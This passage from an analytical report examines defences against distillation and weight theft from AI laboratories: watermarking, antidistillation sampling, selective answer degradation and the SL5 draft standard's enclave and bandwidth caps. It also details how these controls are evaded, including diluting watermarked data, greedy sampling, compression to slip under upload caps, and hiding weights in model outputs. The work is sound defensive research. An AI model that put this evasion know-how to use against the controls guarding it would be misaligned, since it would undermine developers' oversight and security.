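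All answers to mathematics problems push the probe in similar directions, so the tester removes the directions that unmarked models share. If the suspect model was trained on marked answers, what remains should resemble the real key's direction more than the decoys'. If the real key ranks first among 1,000 keys, the p-value is 0.001.

The Meta researchers trained 1,200 student models of 24 kinds on answers from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. At a threshold that would wrongly flag one in 1,000 models not trained on the teacher's answers, the test detected 79 percent of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45 percent when it depended on three. Sander and colleagues' older test detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Many of the undetected students had barely learned any mathematics.

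Each student trained on only 1,900 answers. An insider could collect that many in two days under the quota worked out earlier, so a watermark might help detect a theft that the quota doesn't prevent. But the largest student had 8.2 billion parameters and all the students learned mathematics, so the results are weak evidence about a copy of a frontier model.

### What weakens the mark

Compressing the student's weights to eight bits each barely affected detection, but further training could affect it much more. The table shows the percentage of students detected when the watermark depended on three tokens and the threshold allowed one false accusation in 100.

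| Further training of the student | From its text alone | With its weights and the answers it trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 93 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics | 4 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | 1 | 95 |

Fine-tuning on other data hid the mark from anyone reading the student's text and made the student slightly better at mathematics. A laboratory would probably do such training anyway, even if it didn't know about the watermark. The mark was still in the weights, but the test that found it needs the original training answers, which a developer would have only if it had logged them.

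Mixing in other data can also hide the watermark. With the same three-token watermark, Chang and colleagues detected student models no better than chance when 10 percent or less of the training answers were marked. They needed about 75 percent to detect more than nine in ten. A buyer who added 9,000 unmarked transcripts to 1,000 stolen ones might therefore avoid detection by this test, though the developer could still identify him from its logs.

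The developer also has to guess which subject the thief was after, because a test on the wrong subject can miss a copied model. Among student models trained on mathematics, the researchers caught 83 percent using questions from the same collection, but 4 percent using programming questions and 1 percent using ordinary chat.

### A separate mark for each employee

Anthropic already watermarks Claude's text to comply with European law. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method doesn't favour particular words. The model still picks among likely words, but a key and the preceding words determine the choice instead of a random number. Google DeepMind, which published the method, found no significant difference in how users rated marked and unmarked answers. Researchers inside a laboratory could probably accept such a watermark.

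Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the restricted Mythos models among those whose outputs are marked. But the mark carries no information about the user, so it could at most link a copy to Claude. To link a copy to a person, a developer would need a separate watermark key for each employee, used for every agent that employee starts. No developer appears to have announced such a system.

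Testing a copy against every employee's key could lead to false accusations. With 1,000 employees, a test that wrongly matches one key in 1,000 would implicate one innocent person on average. To keep the chance of any false match near one in 1,000, each match would need a p-value of about one in a million. Sander and colleagues' test can reach that under good conditions. The newer test would need about a million decoy keys, or about 512 million answers from the teacher at the 512 answers per key that Chang and colleagues used. Investigators could still use a weaker match to decide whose logs to read first.

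A correct match might also lead investigators to the wrong person. If a thief copies a colleague's saved transcripts, they carry the colleague's mark. If the thief combines answers from ten people in equal shares, each person's mark covers only a tenth of the data, the level at which the newer test failed.

Some of what an insider can take would carry little or no watermark. A watermark like Anthropic's acts when the software picks a token, so the teacher's raw probabilities don't contain it. One-word grades leave almost no room for it. Anthropic says code also carries less of it than other text, because the exact wording usually matters. An insider who can change the sampling settings could weaken the watermark further by making the model always pick its most likely token, because the watermark key then can't affect the choice.

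Even a good watermark helps only after the answers have been taken, and only if the developer can examine the model trained on them. The developer can run the strongest tests if a laboratory publishes the copy's weights, and can at least test the copy's text if the laboratory sells access. It could do neither if a state gave the copy only to its own hackers. The possibility of being traced might still deter an employee from selling the answers, because the employee can't know what the buyer will do with the copy.

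### How antidistillation sampling works

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to sample a teacher model's answers with two goals. A student trained on the answers should get worse at a chosen task, and the answers should still be ones the teacher would plausibly give.

The developer doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small stand-in called a proxy. It first measures the proxy's error on the task it wants to protect, and calculates which change to the proxy's weights would increase that error fastest. It then saves a second proxy with its weights moved a small distance, ε, in that direction. Write R(v) for the original proxy's probability of token v, and R′(v) for the worsened proxy's. The penalty score for each token is

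D(v) = [log R′(v) − log R(v)] / ε

A high score means that the worsened proxy likes the token more than the original does, so training on it should pull a student in the wrong direction. At ordinary sampling settings, the teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

P(v) × exp(λ D(v))

where P(v) is the teacher's usual probability, and λ sets how much damage to aim for. The developer calculates the harmful direction only once, but has to run both proxies for every token the teacher writes.

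In the earlier example about Australia's capital, suppose λD is 1 for Sydney and 0 for Canberra and Melbourne. The teacher's probability for Sydney then rises from 8 to 19 percent, and the probability for Canberra falls from 90 to 79 percent. The poisoned answer is worse for honest readers as well as for a student.

Savani and colleagues tested this on school and competition mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student. The student scored lower than it had before distillation, while the teacher could still solve 70 percent of the problems. Making the teacher's choices more random could also push the student below its original score, but only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 percent. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that a 20 percent drop in the teacher's accuracy came with a drop of about 40 percent in the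 student's.

That trade-off is good for the defender, but the lost accuracy is a serious problem for a laboratory whose staff use the model all day. Someone who wants the strongest model's help with a proof won't accept one that is 20 percent less accurate. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) also uses a proxy, but to leave a traceable mark in the student. This would suit internal use better if it didn't make the answers worse.

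### Reinforcement learning repairs the damage

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier tests stopped after distillation, while a real laboratory would keep training the student. They distilled a small Qwen student from answers with three levels of poisoning, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent. All three levels made the student worse at first. After reinforcement learning, the students given the two lower levels scored almost as well as one trained on clean answers, and better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone.

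Only the highest level did lasting damage, and the researchers attribute this to the teacher having become very bad. They think even a 10 percent loss would probably be too much for a developer to accept. If these results hold for larger models, antidistillation sampling would make the model much worse for honest staff while barely hindering a well-equipped buyer. The student had only half a billion parameters, though, and the tests covered only mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The damage might be harder to repair on tasks that a program can't score.

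They found a similar pattern when a teacher gives only summaries of its reasoning. A weak model expanded the summaries into full-length reasoning, and a 3-billion-parameter student trained on that reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the student did about as well as one given the real traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini. But in OpenAI's experiment, training on exact traces still worked clearly better than training on summaries at the largest writing budget. OpenAI tested cyber skills with a much stronger teacher and didn't expand the summaries, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

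### Altering answers only for suspects

A developer could give worse answers only to users it suspects of distillation, leaving most users unaffected. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended this in their September advisory. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the changes could include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a different style. CyberInsider adds that developers could route requests to weaker models, and should consider such measures only when they are highly confident.

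The agencies don't want developers to tell a suspect about the change, because the suspect would then look for a way around it. The suspect may notice anyway. The agencies report that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

SecureWorld objects that a distiller can look much like an honest heavy user, who may now wonder whether the developer is secretly degrading his answers. Because honest customers far outnumber distillers, even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million customers are distillers, and its detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one honest customer in 1,000. The developer would then degrade the answers of 900 distillers and 999 honest customers.

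A mistake could do more harm inside a laboratory. Staff query a new model to find out what it can do, and if one of them unknowingly got weaker answers, the company might underestimate a dangerous ability and release the model. The agencies want safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told about any changes, but this would also warn a thief who held one of those jobs.

A developer also has less reason to deceive a suspect with altered answers if the suspect works for it. An outside distiller can replace a banned account within hours, but an employee usually has only one login, and the company can suspend it and ask what the answers were for. Altered answers make more sense against an intruder using a stolen login. Once the security team has confirmed the theft, it can give the owner a new login and send the intruder poor answers while it traces them.

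## The SL5 standard's sealed enclave and the outputs that leave it

A developer could seal the model in an enclave and limit how much data may leave, instead of trying to trace stolen answers. A draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5) describes this arrangement in detail. SL5 is the highest of five levels in RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, and a laboratory at that level could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

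The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Current best practice falls short of SL5, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, and no laboratory appears to have built what the draft standard describes. The draft therefore shows what security specialists would build to protect a frontier model, but its effect on distillation has to be inferred.

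### The layout

The draft standard describes an outer and an inner layer. The outer layer, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites, including offices, joined by encrypted links. Staff can reach it only from hardened rooms where phones, cameras and wireless devices are forbidden.

The inner layer consists of the enclaves that hold the weights. Each enclave is in a single facility, and everything that needs the weights runs inside it, including training and answering queries. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively.

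These rules would make it very slow for agents to run experiments, so the experiments run outside the enclave, in restricted environments on the SL5 Network. The model stays inside and sends out the text, code and commands that the experiments need. A hardware limit on outbound data should keep the weights from leaving by the same route.

### A cap sized for the weights

This limit is part of a control called SC-7(10), which Thiergart and colleagues adapted from the US government's catalogue of security controls. The limit should hold even if a thief goes undetected, because the hardware can't send data any faster. The draft doesn't specify how high the limit is.

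A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. To make its removal take a year, the cap has to be

1,000 gigabytes / 365 ≈ 2.7 gigabytes a day

A thief who had the whole cap to himself could move the 20-gigabyte reference corpus out of the enclave in about a week.

The same cap would block nearly all the legitimate output of a large fleet. The 30,000 agents estimated earlier write up to 78 billion tokens a day, or 312 gigabytes of plain text, and less than 1 percent of that would fit under the cap. If only 3,000 agents ran the withheld model, at 5 tokens a second each, about half of their text would fit.

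Thiergart and colleagues recognise that this could happen. SC-7(10) assumes that models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they aren't, the developer needs other controls, which the draft doesn't specify. At its fastest, the fleet would produce text equal in size to the model about every three days.

### Compression helps the developer and the thief

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* gives the main argument for the assumption. A developer that expected its best model to write vastly more tokens than it was trained on would probably do better to spend more on training. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the number of tokens a model writes in its lifetime might be roughly similar to its parameter count. Also, most of the text a model handles is input, which doesn't have to leave the enclave.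 Redwood Research calls the ratio of written tokens to parameters its main uncertainty.

The proposal also relies on compression. The developer keeps a copy of a weaker model on each side of the boundary. When the strong model writes a token to which the weaker model gives probability p, sending it takes about

−log₂ p bits

If the weaker model gave a token a probability of 0.90, sending that token would take about 0.15 bits, compared with 32 bits for an average token of plain text.

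*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary compression reduces most text to about a third of its size, and that compression with a language model can reduce it to about a tenth. Redwood Research's most optimistic guess is 0.1 bits per token. The table applies these figures to a year of text from the fastest fleet and to the reference corpus, again assuming that the thief can use the whole cap of 2.7 gigabytes a day.

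| Form of the text | Bits per token | Fleet's text in a year | Reference corpus | Time for the corpus to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 114 terabytes | 20 gigabytes | 7 days |
| Ordinary compression | 11 | 38 terabytes | 6.7 gigabytes | 2.4 days |
| Compression with a language model | 3.2 | 11 terabytes | 2 gigabytes | 18 hours |
| Redwood Research's optimistic guess | 0.1 | 0.36 terabytes | 63 megabytes | 33 minutes |

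SC-7(10) assumes that a year of the fleet's text is smaller than the 1-terabyte model, which is true only in the last row. But in that row, the corpus would leave in about half an hour. Compression helps honest work and theft equally, because the corpus is always about 0.02 percent of the fleet's yearly text. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief with query access could use their methods to take more proprietary information per bit.

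Thieves could also compress the weights by an estimated factor of 16 to 100, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). To delay the weights' removal for a year, a cap would therefore have to be far below 2.7 gigabytes a day.

A developer could avoid such a tight cap by checking that the outgoing text is genuine. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a thief who controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers by subtly changing the wording. A second, trusted server processes the same text and checks whether the model would plausibly have picked each token. For a 1-terabyte model that sends out 1 terabyte a day, they estimate that this check would increase the time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200.

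That limit would let through all of the fleet's text, so research could continue normally. But someone could also send out the reference corpus in about half an hour, even as plain text. The check wouldn't catch a distiller either, because the model did write his answers. Better protection for the weights could make distillation easier if the developer responded by loosening the cap.

### A cap sized for distillation

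For the plain-text corpus to take a year to leave, the cap would have to be about 55 megabytes a day, 50 times tighter than the one for the weights. That is about 14 million tokens a day for the whole laboratory, or the output of five agents writing at 30 tokens a second or about 32 agents writing at 5. Research by thousands of agents would be impossible, and a set of 1,000 samples could still leave in 11 hours.

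These calculations are pessimistic about theft, because a real thief would have to share the cap with his colleagues. The developer could also divide the cap among them. If 1,000 researchers shared 2.7 gigabytes a day equally, and the developer compressed outgoing text to a tenth of its size, each researcher could receive almost 7 million tokens a day, more than the rough estimate of 4 million for OpenAI's median researcher. A researcher who used his whole share for theft would need two years to collect the corpus.

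This per-person quota would be too small for the heaviest users and would leave nothing for agents that work without a researcher. But the enclave makes it easier to enforce, because every answer has to cross the same boundary, where the developer can count it. The draft includes bandwidth accounting among its additional measures, though it doesn't propose individual limits.

The draft also lets staff carry larger amounts of data out of the enclave on encrypted drives. If a team used a drive to move a large set of the model's answers, the cap wouldn't apply, and the drive would hold a ready-made training set.

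### Processing answers inside the enclave

Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by processing answers before they leave the enclave. The developer could remove reasoning traces, combine results, extract only the necessary information, or send out high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. Each step would make theft harder in a different way, but each also has drawbacks.

Removing the traces could save a lot of bandwidth. If they made up four fifths of what the agents write, the fastest fleet's traffic would fall from 312 to 62 gigabytes a day, though less than 5 percent of that would still fit under the cap as plain text. The remaining answers would also be less useful to a distiller, but OpenAI's experiment showed that a distiller who can also do reinforcement learning gets most of the benefit without the traces.

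Keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave would make work harder for staff who need to know why the model did something. They would have to study the reasoning with tools inside the enclave, and every change to those tools would have to be tested and signed before use. Redwood Research suggests keeping the reasoning inside unless a monitoring model flags it for review, which would reduce the problem. But a monitor can flag only what it was designed to detect, and researchers often find unexpected behaviour by reading many ordinary transcripts.

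Releasing only combined results would do much more to prevent distillation. A test of 10,000 problems might produce 62.5 million tokens, or 250 megabytes, but the average score takes only a few bytes and would teach a student model almost nothing. This would work for routine tests and monitoring training runs, but not for a researcher who wants to see which problems the model got wrong, or for an agent that writes software, because the code itself has to leave the enclave.

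Sending out only plans would take little bandwidth, even if the model planned thousands of experiments a day. It would also give a distiller few examples of how the model carries out its work. But the plans might be the most valuable thing the model writes, because they show which experiments a leading laboratory considers worth running. A rival could use them without training a student model.

The weaker models would also do the work worse. If Anthropic's employees are right about how much their best internal model improved on the previous one, a laboratory would lose a lot by limiting its strongest model to planning.

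A developer could also move the systems that need the most data into the enclave, so their traffic never crosses the boundary. A team that trains smaller models on a withheld model's answers could do all of its work there. But the team could no longer change its code quickly, and every program added to the enclave gives an attacker another possible route to the weights.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

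Rinberg and colleagues tested a much stricter limit. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tries to solve a problem, then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the answers, ten bits in total, have to leave the enclave, because a copy of Haiku inside can produce the same questions. The researchers suggest that the most capable models could communicate only this way, while a weaker model outside writes the full answers for users.

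They took the problems that Opus could solve but Haiku had got wrong, and measured how many Haiku then got right. To see how much Opus contributed, they repeated the test with Haiku answering its own questions.

| Test | Problems fixed with Opus's answers | Problems fixed with Haiku's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 23% | 19% |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 38% | 36% |
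| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 7% | 11% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 8% | 7% |

Most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. More than nine in ten of the expert problems that Opus could solve remained unsolved. Opus could also see the correct answers while it replied, which nobody could give it for a real research problem. Having a stronger model write the queries would help, since the share of these expert problems solved rose to 13 percent when Opus wrote them. But for now, users would lose most of the stronger model's advantage.

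A distiller would lose most of it too. A cap on data would hardly slow him down, because the ten-bit replies to 800,000 problems would total only 1 megabyte. But training on Haiku's revised solutions would teach a student model little that Haiku couldn't already do. The general difficulty with processing answers inside the enclave is that an answer useful to a researcher is usually useful to a distiller too.

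### What the draft does about distillation

Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs, "which could be used to distill or reverse engineer" it, among the assets that SL5 must protect, and want those outputs kept confidential. But no control in the draft is designed specifically to prevent distillation, and SC-7(10) discusses only the removal of the models themselves.

The draft's open questions don't mention distillation either. The main ones are whether private companies can vet staff well enough, whether software can detect malicious data, and whether long-distance links between sites can be made secure. An appendix raises the question of how large the bandwidth cap should be, but only in relation to the model's size and the expected attacker. The Task Force's description of its mission doesn't discuss distillation.

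Redwood Research considers a different kind of distillation, in which hackers train a smaller copy of the model on the laboratory's own processors and then steal the copy's weights. Redwood concludes that they would struggle to hide such a large training run. It also warns that hackers could use the model without being monitored, but considers this much less serious than losing the weights.

The draft's other measures would probably do more against distillation than the cap. Answers that leave the enclave stay on a network with no outside connection, so an intruder couldn't query the model from home with a stolen login. An insider would have to carry the answers out of a hardened room, and couldn't photograph them with a phone. Only people with the highest internal clearance may enter these rooms without an escort, and at least two must be present at all times.

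An insider might still smuggle the corpus out on a memory card. Redwood Research proposes searching and scanning everyone who leaves a data centre. Applying the same rule to every room with access to the SL5 Network would make smuggling harder, but it would burden hundreds of researchers every day.

The rooms would also change how a laboratory works, because everyone who queried the protected model would need the highest clearance or a constant escort, and partners and contractors couldn't use it remotely. Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own research. At that point, a model might be worth more for internal work than for sale to customers, so the laboratory might accept these restrictions.

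Some of the model's work, such as a proof for publication or code for a product, would still have to leave the network. The draft's rules on screening data cover malicious material coming in. Later versions will add controls from existing government frameworks, which may cover material going out. Until then, a laboratory that followed the draft would need its own rules on which answers may leave, who approves them and how to record them.
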